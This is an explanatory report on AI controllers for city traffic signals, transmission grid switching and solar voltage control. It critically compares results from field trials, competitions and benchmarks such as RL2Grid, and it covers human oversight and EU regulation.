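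In a switch-on, switch-off trial, the city alternates between the old signal timing and the new controller over a few weeks. If traffic changes during the trial, the order affects the result. Suppose traffic declines, so that the old timing would produce delays of 48, 46, 44 and 42 seconds in four successive weeks, and the new controller cuts each delay by 3 seconds. If the old timing runs in weeks 1 and 4 and the new controller in weeks 2 and 3, the averages are 45 and 42 seconds, which gives the correct saving. If the new controller runs in weeks 2 and 4 instead, its weeks are quieter on average and it appears to save 5 seconds. Roadworks or a new lane that stay in place for the whole trial affect both controllers.

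Neither design helps if the old timing was bad. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes a test in Birmingham, Michigan, where a new timing tool cut time at intersections by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Liu, the researcher behind the tool, puts little weight on these numbers because the town's fixed timings relied on old traffic counts: "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to."

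### Shanghai

Shanghai's traffic police began testing their "traffic congestion management model" in March 2025. Pan (潘, 2026), in *AI“接管”红绿灯,平均车速提升12.9%*, explains how it deals with vehicles that block an intersection because the road ahead is full. The software detects the blockage in camera images and chooses one of four tactics taken from police practice. It can stop more traffic from entering, do nothing if the blockage is likely to clear by itself, release part of the queue before holding the rest, or hold the traffic until the intersection is clear and then release it. It sends the command directly to the signals without human approval.

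On Wanhangdu Road, for example, the software splits one upstream green light into two with a short pause between them, so vehicles reach the next intersection in smaller groups. The pause has the same purpose as holding the queue at signal A in the two-signal example.

The developers trained the software on more than 6,000 labelled traffic scenes, partly to teach it that a lorry making a compulsory stop before a right turn is not a blockage. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The police also mention 48 rounds of tuning with experienced officers, but do not say whether any of them involved reinforcement learning. In one pilot area the software coordinates 20 intersections as a whole, which sounds more like central control than a team of agents.

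The police have published citywide results three times. Yang (杨, 2026) reported the January figure in a Shanghai newspaper, and Xinhua (新华社, 2026) reported the July figures in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵*. Zhou (周, 2026) gives the December figures in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源*.

| 2026 | Intersections covered | Speed at intersections | Speed on key roads | Speed in core areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 360 | +12.9% | not given | not given |
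| July | over 1,200 | +4.1% | +14.3% | +12% |
| December | over 1,800 | +11.9% | +13.4% | +10.6% |

The figures for intersections are hard to reconcile. If the first 360 kept their gain of 12.9% and all intersections count equally, the 840 or so added by July gained about 0.3% on average. If the first 1,200 then stayed at 4.1%, the 600 added by December must have gained about 27%. It seems more likely that the police changed the comparison dates or the averaging method, but none of the three reports gives those dates.

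The January figure is the best documented. It is based on data from an outside navigation company, which show the average speed rising from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h (an increase of 12.2%, not 12.9%). Yang does not report how traffic volume changed across the 360 intersections, so lighter traffic could explain part of the increase.

The police did report traffic volume for the pilot area of 20 intersections. Average speed there rose by 13.2% even though traffic grew by 14.9%, so lighter traffic can't explain the gain. This makes it the most convincing of Shanghai's results, though it would be stronger if the police had said whether they also changed any lanes in the area.

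The largest reported gain was at the intersection of Changhai Road and Hengren Road, where cars waiting for a full hospital car park had been blocking one direction while the lanes in the other were nearly empty. The software identified the cause and proposed a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand. Speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h with 19.1% more traffic, but the extra lane may account for much of this. According to Xinhua, the newer version of the software also proposes lane changes elsewhere, so the later citywide figures may include the effects of rebuilt roads.

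### Beijing

A system by the company ZKBRAIN runs the signals at 19 intersections in Beijing's Haidian district. Beijing Daily's (北京日报) *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that in the Sidaokou area, which has 13 of the intersections, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. The newspaper doesn't define the index or say who measured these changes, which periods were compared or whether traffic volume changed.

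Cameras track vehicles and pedestrians, and software uses this data to build a digital copy of the traffic. The software can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a queue builds up. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, attributes the timing to "proprietary algorithms", so it is unclear whether they learned from rewards.

Beijing Daily contrasts the system with signals that repeat the same timing all day. If Sidaokou had such signals before, a good actuated controller might have achieved part of the gain, as simple rules often did in simulation.

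A separate system has timed signals in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June 2026 and covers 62 intersections. Beijing News's (新京报) *AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) reports that a car driving the length of Chaoyang Road and back outside peak hours now stops seven or eight times at 58 signals, down from 18 or 19. These figures cover only stops on the main road, and longer greens there could lengthen waits on the side streets. The newspaper also warns that the system depends on sensors and network connections, and calls for plans that let staff take over quickly if either fails.

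### San Anselmo

In August 2025, San Anselmo, California, installed a traffic signal system by Roundabout Technologies at the Hub, the busiest intersection in Marin County. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) explains that the system tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best of a set of permitted signal plans. Such a system can work without a learned policy because it can find the best plan by simulation. Restricting it to permitted plans is a safeguard.

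The Department of Transportation reports that drivers spend about 30% less time in traffic at the Hub and save a combined 91 hours. Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?* adds that the 91 hours are saved each day across 65,000 vehicles, which works out to about 5 seconds per vehicle. If that were a 30% reduction, the average vehicle would previously have spent only 17 seconds in traffic, which is implausibly little for an intersection known for its queues. The 30% therefore probably applies only to peak hours, as Governing reports. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the town's public works director gave a lower estimate of about 25% for 4 to 6 p.m.

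Roundabout Technologies, which sells the system, did the initial analysis. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect. The town decided to repeat the last traffic study at the Hub, from 2023, so that the two would be comparable. A repeated study would remove the vendor's influence, but it would still be a before-and-after comparison with at least two years between measurements.

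The town could test the system by switching it on and off, at little extra cost, if the old timing still works. It paid about $30,000 to install the system at the Hub and expects to pay $12,000 a year to run it, so the system could be worthwhile even if the true gain is much smaller than 30%.

San Anselmo has a grant to install the system at all 12 of its signals, which would then exchange information. But the main road continues into other towns. MTC's *San Anselmo Sir Francis Drake Blvd*, a summary of an earlier retiming project, lists 16 signals along the route, including two that belong to San Rafael and one each to Fairfax and Ross. All four towns would have to agree to coordinate the whole road.

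In Boston, Google's Project Green Light suggests new signal timings, and staff at the city's traffic centre decide which to use. The city reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5% at the adjusted locations, according to an evaluation with INRIX, an outside traffic data company.

### Traffic-R1

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their system in a switch-on, switch-off trial, and in *Traffic-R1* they also explain how it learned. They started with a small language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. The model receives a written description of the queues at an intersection, writes out its reasoning, and names the phase that should get the green light.

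The first stage of training used 3,000 traffic situations, each with an action approved by human experts. The model produced several answers for each situation, and an answer earned a reward if it matched the experts' choice. The training program then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward. For example, if one of four answers matches and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The matching answer gets +0.75 and becomes more likely, while the others get −0.25 and become less likely.

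In the second stage, the model controlled a simulated grid of 16 intersections, and the reward depended on queue lengths and waiting times. The program divided the total reward for each run equally among the decisions in it. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because a bad decision in a good run gets as much credit as the good ones.

Traffic-R1 now helps plan the signals at ten intersections used by more than 55,000 drivers a day in a large Chinese city. For routine traffic, another program forecasts the next day's flows from the previous 30 days, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and traffic staff review and approve it. Traffic-R1 changes signals in real time only in response to incidents, under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues write that regulations and safety requirements prevent the model from controlling signals directly.

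For six weeks, the researchers alternated each week between Traffic-R1 and manual control by the city's operators, and measured queues on weekdays from 4 to 7:30 p.m.:

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff time per day (hours) | over 2 | over 0.5 | about −75% |

The improvements reported in the abstract are smaller, with queues more than 5% shorter and staff workload halved. Because the methods alternated by week, a gradual change in traffic or long-lasting roadworks would distort this comparison far less than a before-and-after one. But each method was used for only about three weeks, and Zou and colleagues report neither traffic volumes nor results for individual weeks. One unusually busy week under manual control could therefore explain part of the difference. The developers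 also took the measurements themselves, and some of them work for the technology company PCITECH.

The saving in staff time is much larger than the reduction in queues, and less likely to be due to chance. Because the trial compared Traffic-R1 only with manual control, it can't show whether Traffic-R1 would beat a well-timed actuated system. In simulation, travel times on unfamiliar roads were 1% to 7% shorter with Traffic-R1 than with max-pressure control.

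### Buses, cyclists and pedestrians

The main figures from all four places describe vehicles. The sensors at the Hub detect pedestrians and cyclists, but the reported saving is in drivers' hours. In the city that uses Traffic-R1, a pedestrian phase is compulsory in the morning and evening peaks, but the trial did not measure how long pedestrians waited. The researchers also could not collect drivers' opinions.

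In San Jose, California, traffic signals extend a green light or shorten a red one when a bus approaches, using technology from the company LYT. City officials say that buses now travel 20% faster, according to Local News Matters (2026). This figure doesn't cover drivers and pedestrians on cross streets, who may wait longer when the signals favor a bus.

Staff of the Monterey County transport agency, TAMC (2026), reported shorter travel times on Highway 68 in California after a new adaptive system went live, but these early results cover only the main direction of traffic in peak hours.

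Shanghai has published some results for cyclists. In the Wujiaochang shopping district, where couriers deliver about 42,000 orders, cyclists going straight often got in the way of cars turning right. On the software's advice, the police widened the cycle lane at one intersection and added a red light that stops right-turning cars when the queue of cyclists is long. Zhou reports that the system's alerts about conflicts between cars and cyclists in the evening peak fell from more than 300 a day to just over 20. A delivery rider said the route had become smoother. The police made both changes at once, so their effects can't be separated, and they did not report how much longer drivers now wait to turn right.

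## Preventing overloads in a transmission grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants, wind farms and solar parks to the local grids that supply homes and businesses. Its operator has to keep every line within its limits while demand, wind and sunshine change. Since 2019, researchers have trained agents for this task, mostly in one shared simulator.

### How one overload leads to another

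A transmission line heats up when it carries more power than its thermal limit allows. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that the line may then sag dangerously close to the ground or damage other equipment, so it is often better to disconnect it. Its power then spreads over the remaining lines according to the laws of physics, and may overload some of those too.

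Suppose three identical parallel lines supply a city. Each can carry up to 100 megawatts (MW), and they share a load of 240 MW, or 80 MW each. If lightning knocks out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. If these overloaded lines also disconnect, the city loses power, even though no line was overloaded at the start. Operators therefore follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after any single component fails. Here, the rule limits the total load to 200 MW, or about 67 MW per line.

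### Changing generation or changing connections

One remedy is redispatch, in which some plants produce less and others more. This disrupts the plant owners' plans and costs money.

The other remedy is to reconnect equipment inside a substation. The lines, generators and loads (groups of consumers) at a substation connect to metal conductors called *busbars*. In most research models, each substation has two busbars, and power flows only between elements on the same busbar. Moving some elements to the other busbar splits the substation into two nodes, so power takes different routes.

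In this invented example, a substation has two generators, which produce 110 and 70 MW, and two lines to the same city. Each line can carry 115 MW. When the generators and lines all share one busbar, line X carries twice as much power as line Y because it has half the resistance.

| | Line X (MW) | Line Y (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One busbar | 120 | 60 |
| Redispatch | 115 | 57.5 |
| Split substation | 110 | 70 |

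To relieve line X by redispatch, the operator has to cut generation by 7.5 MW at the substation and buy 7.5 MW from a plant near the city. The operator can instead put the 110 MW generator and line X on one busbar, and the 70 MW generator and line Y on the other. Both lines are then within their limits and no generator changes its output. However, if line X fails, the 110 MW generator loses its only connection to the grid.

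Switching costs almost nothing because staff can do it remotely, although experts disagree about how often they can use a switch without wearing it out. The main difficulty is the number of possibilities. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give this formula for the number of configurations of a substation with two busbars:

N = 2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1

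With 4 lines, 2 generators and 1 load, the formula gives N = 2⁶ − 2³ − 1 = 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Seven elements can be arranged on two busbars in 128 ways, but swapping the busbars changes nothing, so only 64 arrangements are distinct. The other two terms are meant to remove arrangements in which a busbar has a generator or load but no line to the rest of the grid. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula that gives 57. A direct count confirms 57, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

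Each additional element roughly doubles the number of configurations. With 17 elements, the first term is 65,536, and some substations in the larger grids of RL2Grid have more than 65,000 configurations. The choices at different substations also multiply. For a grid with 14 substations, de Mol and colleagues count 178 ways to reconfigure a single substation, but about 390 billion configurations of the whole grid.

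They shorten the list by requiring at least two lines on every busbar in use, so that the failure of one line can't cut off a generator or load. This requirement rules out the split in the example above and leaves 73 actions and about 330,000 configurations for the whole grid.

According to the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, conventional optimisation methods for this problem tend to be slow, consider only a few substations, simplify the physics or plan for a single moment. The last limitation is serious because switching now affects which remedies will be available later. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that learning could also find cheap actions that human dispatchers do not know or are not used to.

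### The competitions

In 2019, RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The organisers, Marot, Donnot and colleagues, wanted to encourage work on reinforcement learning for grid operation (*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, 2021). After the first competition, RTE's open-source simulator Grid2Op replaced an earlier program.

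Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. According to TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, human operators receive snapshots of the grid at the same interval. By default, an agent can change one substation and one line per step. A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects, and the agent must then wait ten steps before reconnecting it. The episode ends in a blackout if any generator or load loses its connection. The simulator regulates voltage automatically, although voltage is a major problem in local grids with many solar panels.

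The survey by van der Sar and colleagues describes how the task and the winning methods changed:

| Competition | Substations | New element | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching over one month | Two winners: a learned policy alone, and one that simulated its best suggestions first |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | A policy that learned which configuration to aim for |
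| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Sudden line outages, redispatch | A learned shortlist, from which the program chose by simulation |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Learned suggestions, fixed rules and redispatch in emergencies |
| 2022 | 118 | Less than 3% fossil power | Tree search and a redispatch optimiser |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of the 2022 task | An imitation-based agent and a redispatch optimiser |

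*Reinforcement Learning for Energies of the Future and Carbon Neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski et al., 2022) describes several goals of the 2022 task, including balancing production and consumption, reducing energy losses and keeping people and equipment safe. The 2023 competition attracted 12 teams and 410 submissions.

Only one leading entry, a 2019 winner, never used simulation to check its choices. Later winners all combined learning with rules or simulation, and some successful entries used no learning. In 2022, the second-placed team simulated 314 switching actions whenever the grid was in danger and chose the best. It had also tried reinforcement learning, but the results were no better.

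### What RL2Grid tests

Competition teams chose their own inputs, actions and rules, so their rankings do not show which learning method works best. The RL2Grid benchmark tests every method under the same conditions. Researchers at MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Edinburgh built it with RTE, the British operator National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz.

The benchmark has 39 tasks on seven simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 tasks the agent switches lines and busbar connections. In the other seven it changes the output of generators and any batteries. Each episode lasts a month, or about 8,000 steps, whereas most earlier work used week-long episodes. Some grids also have planned maintenance and an opponent that imitates events such as storms by disconnecting lines at random.

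The switching tasks have up to five difficulty levels. The easiest level has 50 actions, and the hardest level on the largest grids has more than 70,000. Marchesini and colleagues chose the actions for the easier levels by running simulations for 72 hours and ranking each action by how long the grid kept running with it.

The reward after each step has three terms:

R = α R_survive + β R_overload + η R_cost

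The survival term, between 0 and 1, is a bonus for every step without a blackout. The overload term, between −1 and 1, rises with the spare capacity on the lines and includes a penalty for disconnected lines. The cost term, between −1 and 0, penalizes redispatch and energy lost in transmission.

After trying several values, the researchers set the weights α, β and η to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 for switching, and raised the cost weight η to 0.6 for redispatch. A redispatch that raises the overload term by 0.2 gains 0.06 from that term, so it increases the immediate reward only if it lowers the cost term by less than 0.1. The formula does not account for who bears the cost, so an agent could turn down the same wind farm every day and get as high a reward as if it spread the cuts among several owners.

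They also chose a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three values they tried. At five minutes per step, a reward one hour later counts for 28% of its value and a reward two hours later for 8%. Training therefore gives the agents little reward for preparing in the morning for the evening peak, although their benchmark score covers a whole month.

### How long the grids survived

The survival rate is the share of the month that passes before a blackout, averaged over the last 500 training episodes of five runs. The table shows the results for PPO on the easiest level, with 50 switching actions. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while all lines are below 95% of their capacity. Under the restoring rule, the program returns substations to their original configuration during these periods.

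| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule extended survival from about 22 days to almost the whole month. A healthy grid usually needs no intervention, and without the rule an agent has to learn this by trying many harmful actions. The rule helped deep Q-learning even more, raising its survival score from 0.07 to 0.86. In other tests on a similar 14-substation grid, a program that never acted survived about a fifth of the time, so deep Q-learning without the rule may have been worse than no controller.

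None of the tested methods survived more than 29% of the month (just under nine days) on the larger grids. Agents that could only change generation survived at most 25% of the month on any grid.

Short training may partly explain the failure. Marchesini and colleagues limited each run to 48 hours on ordinary processors, and agents with the extra rules completed fewer steps in that time. The benchmark therefore shows that agents trained with standard methods do not quickly learn to operate these grids well, but they might do better with more computing power.

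### Why safety constraints made results worse

The researchers also tested whether stating the safety requirements as explicit constraints would make an agent behave more safely. One constraint forbids failing to meet demand or splitting the grid into separate islands. The other limits how often lines may be overloaded or disconnect as a result.

A version of PPO called Lagrangian PPO turns each constraint into an adjustable penalty. In simplified form, it maximises

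expected reward − λ × (expected violations − permitted violations)

The program raises λ while violations exceed the permitted number and lowers it otherwise. With 30 violations, 10 permitted and λ at 2, the penalty is 40. If λ rises to 5 and violations stay at 30, the penalty is 100.

Even on the 14-substation grid with 50 actions, the constrained agents did poorly at keeping the grid running. They still broke both limits, and they overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. Marchesini and colleagues think the constraints make the task harder to learn, since the agent receives a penalty for every violation. An agent that hasn't learned to run the grid can't keep its lines within their limits either. The growing penalty probably makes this worse, because almost everything the agent tries at the start of training leads to a violation.

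This was one method on one grid, so other ways of enforcing constraints may work better. Lagrangian PPO discourages violations but doesn't block them. On Interstate 24, by contrast, a safety guard removed forbidden speed limits before the program could post them. A similar guard for a grid would usually have to simulate actions to identify the dangerous ones.

### A rule that simulates every action

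RL2Grid compares learning methods only with one another. In their survey, van der Sar and colleagues also tested a greedy rule on a 14-substation grid. When a line reaches 95% of its capacity, the rule simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the highest load on any line. For the tests with random outages, they trained the PPO agents separately with such outages.

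| | Time survived, no outages | Time survived, random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| PPO | 87.3% | 5.7% |
| PPO with tuned design | 96.9% | 8.6% |
| Greedy rule | 100% | 9.0% |

The greedy rule did best in both tests, although it looks only five minutes ahead. It took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 or 3 for PPO, but that is easily fast enough for a grid that staff check every five minutes. Speed matters when there are tens of thousands of possible actions, or when the program must also simulate the failure of every line after each action.

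With random outages, no agent completed a single episode. This may be partly due to the scenarios, since the survey cites evidence that the grid becomes almost impossible to run without certain lines. Cutting the list of actions from 133 to nine robust ones also helped here, raising PPO's survival from 5.7% to 6.9% of the time and the greedy rule's from 9.0% to 9.9%.

### One agent per substation

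A natural way to handle so many actions is to give each substation its own agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2023) tests this on a grid with five substations, three of them large enough to need an agent. A fixed rule activates the agents when a line is close to its limit, and another calls them in order, starting with the substation whose lines are most heavily loaded.

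Some of the agents learned independently. Others had a form of centralised training, which also used estimates of how well the agents likely to act next would do. With PPO, both versions learned to run the grid perfectly, but a single agent controlling all the substations did too, and learned faster. With a different learning method, soft actor-critic, centralised training clearly helped, because agents trained this way avoided the instability of the independent ones.

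In the earlier design, a rule chose a substation before that substation's agent chose an action. De Mol and colleagues reversed this order. Every substation agent first proposes a change, and a coordinator then picks one proposal, so the coordinator can compare specific actions.

Only the agent whose proposal the coordinator picks receives the reward. If the grid then runs safely for several hours without further action, that agent also receives the rewards from those hours. This is a simple form of credit assignment, but an agent learns nothing from its good proposals if the coordinator keeps picking those of other agents.

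The researchers compared several combinations on a 14-substation grid. The table shows how many steps each combination survived on average, out of the 8,064 steps (28 days) in an episode.

| | No outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,528 | 350 |
| Single PPO agent | 6,744 | 517 |
| Greedy rule for the whole grid | 7,717 | 622 |
| Learned substation agents, rule-based coordinator | 1,534 | not tested |
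| Learned substation agents, learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |
| Greedy substation agents, learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |

Splitting control helped only when the coordinator also learned. With a rule that favours the most overloaded substation, the learned agents lasted barely longer than a program that did nothing. A second rule-based coordinator, which chose between proposals using the agents' own value estimates, reached 2,316 steps. De Mol and colleagues conclude that choosing between substations requires long-term planning, which a learned coordinator can provide even if the proposals come from a rule that looks only one step ahead.

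With random outages, the fully learned team survived almost four days on average, more than twice as long as the single agent. These figures are less certain than the others because they come from the training run that did best on separate validation scenarios, and because results varied by almost as much as the average. For the version with greedy substation agents, only two of ten training runs finished because simulating every action took so long.

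The two most successful designs also differ in how many of their agents learn. With greedy substation agents, only the coordinator learns. The other agents don't change while it does, which may explain why it learned so quickly. The fully learned team succeeds only when a substation agent proposes a good action and the coordinator chooses it.

These designs divide the actions among substation agents, but each agent still observes the whole grid. That would not suit neighbouring operators who want to keep their data private. De Mol and colleagues suggest letting each agent observe only its own neighbourhood, which would also limit how much training data it needs as the grid grows. They have not yet tested their approach on 118 substations.

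### Learning from simulated outcomes

Some of the best recent results come from programs that use a simulator to learn which actions would work. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to copy an expert's decisions, a method called imitation learning. The expert was a greedy rule that tries 2,030 actions on a 118-substation grid.

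Ordinary imitation learning records only the expert's choice. Hassouna and colleagues also kept the simulated results of all the other actions. They scored each action as 1 minus the highest line load it would cause, then gave it a weight proportional to e^(score/0.01), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose three actions would leave the most heavily loaded line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its capacity. Their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. The network learns that the first two are good and the third is much worse. With ordinary imitation, it would learn only to choose the first, although the second is nearly as good and may be better in a slightly different situation.

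In the competition, a program scores 0 on this grid for doing nothing, 80 for completing every week-long episode, and up to 100 if it also minimises costs and energy losses.

| | Average score | Median survival (steps out of 2,016) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| Ordinary imitation | 38.3 | 1,048 |
| Imitation with weighted actions | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| The same with a check for line failures | 44.4 | 1,299 |

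The network beat the expert it had learned from by 17%. It also beat the comparison's best earlier reinforcement learning agent, which scored 41.8. The researchers had given that agent the same correction for actions that Grid2Op wrongly rejected when a line was disconnected. The correction alone raised another learned agent's score from 37.1 to 39.4, so programming details can matter almost as much as the learning method.

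The neural network still relies on simulation when it runs. It ranks the actions, and the program simulates them in that order until it finds one that brings every line below 90% of its capacity. The last version in the table checks the ten highest-ranked actions against the N-1 rule by simulating each action with one line failed at a time, for every line but one. The ranking reduces this check to 1,850 simulations, from about 376,000 for all 2,030 actions.

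The design of the neural network also affects the result. Hassouna and colleagues represent the grid as a graph, with connected equipment as linked points. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) addresses a weakness of such graphs. If a substation's two busbars aren't linked, the neural network can't easily learn what moving equipment between them would do. Adding these links improved its predictions.

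*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) combines a prediction of this kind with reinforcement learning. One network predicts the highest line load after each possible action. The program keeps only the actions with the lowest predicted loads, 64 on the smallest grid and 512 on the larger ones. A PPO policy then chooses among them, using scores that also take the predicted loads into account. The network learns the physics of the grid from simulated examples, although the researchers describe the method as encoding that physics.

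The method survived all five test weeks on a 14-substation grid, as did an exhaustive search. On 36 substations it earned 94.6% of the reward of the exhaustive search, with decisions about 200 times faster. On 118 substations the results were much weaker:

| 118 substations | Steps survived (out of 2,017) | Time per step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 113 | 18 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 435 | 32 |
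| Agent based on the 2023 competition winner | 718 | 81 |

Restricting the choice of actions made PPO last almost four times as long, but the older agent, which its developers had tailored to this grid, lasted even longer. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their limit of one action per step, as the task allows several. Even the best agent caused a blackout after two and a half days on average. The simulated outages can hit three lines at once, which is harsher than the single failure that the N-1 rule covers.

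### What operators do today

According to Marchesini and colleagues, operators still change substation configurations by hand, based on what has worked before, and prefer to keep the grid in its usual configuration when nothing is wrong. De Mol and colleagues write that operators rely on experience or predefined manuals because it is hard to find the best solution in time with computer methods. They also cite GridOptions, a tool that staff at the Dutch grid operator TenneT and others developed to plan configuration changes on a real grid one day ahead.

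None of the agents controlled a real grid in these tests. A national grid can have thousands of nodes, and its operators can't connect every element to every busbar. They also do everything they can to keep lines from overheating, while Grid2Op lets an overloaded line run for several steps and then disconnects it.

For the near future, most of these researchers want their programs to assist human staff. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues, all at RTE, argued that operators face too much information and too many separate applications, and need a single interactive system. Hassouna and colleagues intend their program only to recommend actions, with qualified operators making the final decision. A ranked list suits this purpose because staff can reject the first suggestion for reasons that aren't in the program's data, such as a crew working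 at the substation.

The 2021 competition tested whether an agent could recognise when it needed help. An agent earned points for raising an alarm in good time before a blackout, and more if it correctly named which of three areas was affected. Each agent had a limited budget for alarms, since operators would soon ignore a program that raised them constantly.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic or in the supply of electricity. A safety component here is one that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety, so a program that prevents dangerous overloads is more likely to qualify than one that only looks for cheaper ways to run the grid. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and enable people to oversee the system and override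 or stop it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

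## Voltage control in local grids with many solar owners

Rooftop solar panels feed power into the local grids that supply streets and small towns. The operator of such a grid has to prevent overloaded lines and keep the panels from pushing the voltage too high. Many of the devices that can help limit the voltage belong to the panels' owners.

### How panels raise the voltage

Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 1.00 is normal, and the usual limits are 0.95 and 1.05. When houses draw power, the voltage falls towards the end of the cable. When their panels produce more than they use, power flows back towards the substation and the voltage rises. A formula in Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, simplifies near normal voltage to:

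voltage rise ≈ R × P + X × Q

P is the real power a house exports, which can run appliances. Q is *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and a device in every cycle of the alternating current and delivers no net energy. The cable's resistance R and reactance X determine how strongly P and Q, respectively, affect the voltage. The *inverter*, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, can feed in reactive power (Q is positive) or absorb it (Q is negative).

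Suppose R and X are both 0.05. Exporting 1.2 units of real power raises the voltage from 1.00 to 1.06, above the limit. If the inverter also absorbs 0.4 units of reactive power, the voltage falls to 1.04.

Absorbing reactive power increases energy losses in the cable. These losses are roughly R × (P² + Q²), so they rise from 0.072 to 0.080, or by 11%. The inverter also has a maximum capacity S, and P² + Q² cannot exceed S². Here it needs a capacity of about 1.26. If it has only 1.2, it must reduce real power to 1.13, which is called *curtailment*. Without any reactive power, the owner would have to reduce exports to 1.0.

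The example overstates how effective reactive power usually is, because resistance in local grids is typically much higher than reactance. If X were 0.005, absorbing the same 0.4 units would lower the voltage only from 1.060 to 1.058. Operators may therefore need curtailment as well. In a simulation with 16 solar units, *Least-Cost Overvoltage Control in PV-Rich Distribution Networks via Unbalanced Optimal Power Flow* (2026) found that using both required nearly 40% less curtailment than using curtailment alone.

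### Why owners at the end of the cable lose most

The operator wants to keep the voltage within its limits and losses low, while each owner wants to sell all the power their panels produce. The owners' interests also conflict with each other because their houses are at different points along the cable. Suppose two houses each export 1 unit, and each stretch of cable has a resistance of 0.02. The first stretch carries power from both houses and the second only from the far house, so the voltage rises from 1.00 at the start of the cable to 1.04 at the near house and 1.06 at the far one.

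| | Near house exports | Far house exports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control (voltage too high) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Least total curtailment | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Equal curtailment | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

A unit from the far house passes through both stretches, so curtailing it lowers the far voltage twice as much as curtailing a unit from the near house. The solution that curtails the least in total therefore puts the whole burden on the owner of the far house. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the *price of fairness* as the share of the best total that a fairer solution gives up. Here it is (1.75 − 1.67) / 1.75, or about 5%.

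Real households show the same uneven pattern, so an operator that looks only at average losses would miss the worst-affected homes. According to the Australian PV Institute's *Rooftop solar PV curtailment raises fairness concerns*, curtailment in a South Australian study reduced exports by less than 1% on average, but a few homes repeatedly lost up to 20% of their generation. pv magazine's *Distributed PV, battery storage curtailment in low-voltage networks* (2023) describes a later study of 1,300 households. Homes with only solar panels lost an average of 1.5%, and those that also had batteries lost 0.2%, but some sites lost up to 25%.

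### One agent per inverter

Wang and colleagues built an open-source benchmark to compare learning methods on this problem. It has three simulated grids, with 33, 141 and 322 *buses*, the points where equipment connects to the grid. The grids contain 6, 22 and 38 solar inverters respectively, each with its own agent. The consumption data come from 232 Portuguese customers over three years, and the solar data come from Belgium's grid operator. To make the task hard, the researchers gave the panels a total capacity of 2.5 or 4 times the maximum consumption.

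Every three minutes, each agent observes the voltages and power flows in its region and chooses how much reactive power its inverter feeds in or absorbs. All agents receive the same reward, which is the negative sum of the average voltage penalty over all buses and 0.1 times the average amount of reactive power. The researchers tried three voltage penalties: the voltage's distance from 1.00, the square of that distance, and a bowl-shaped curve that is shallow within the voltage limits and steep outside them.

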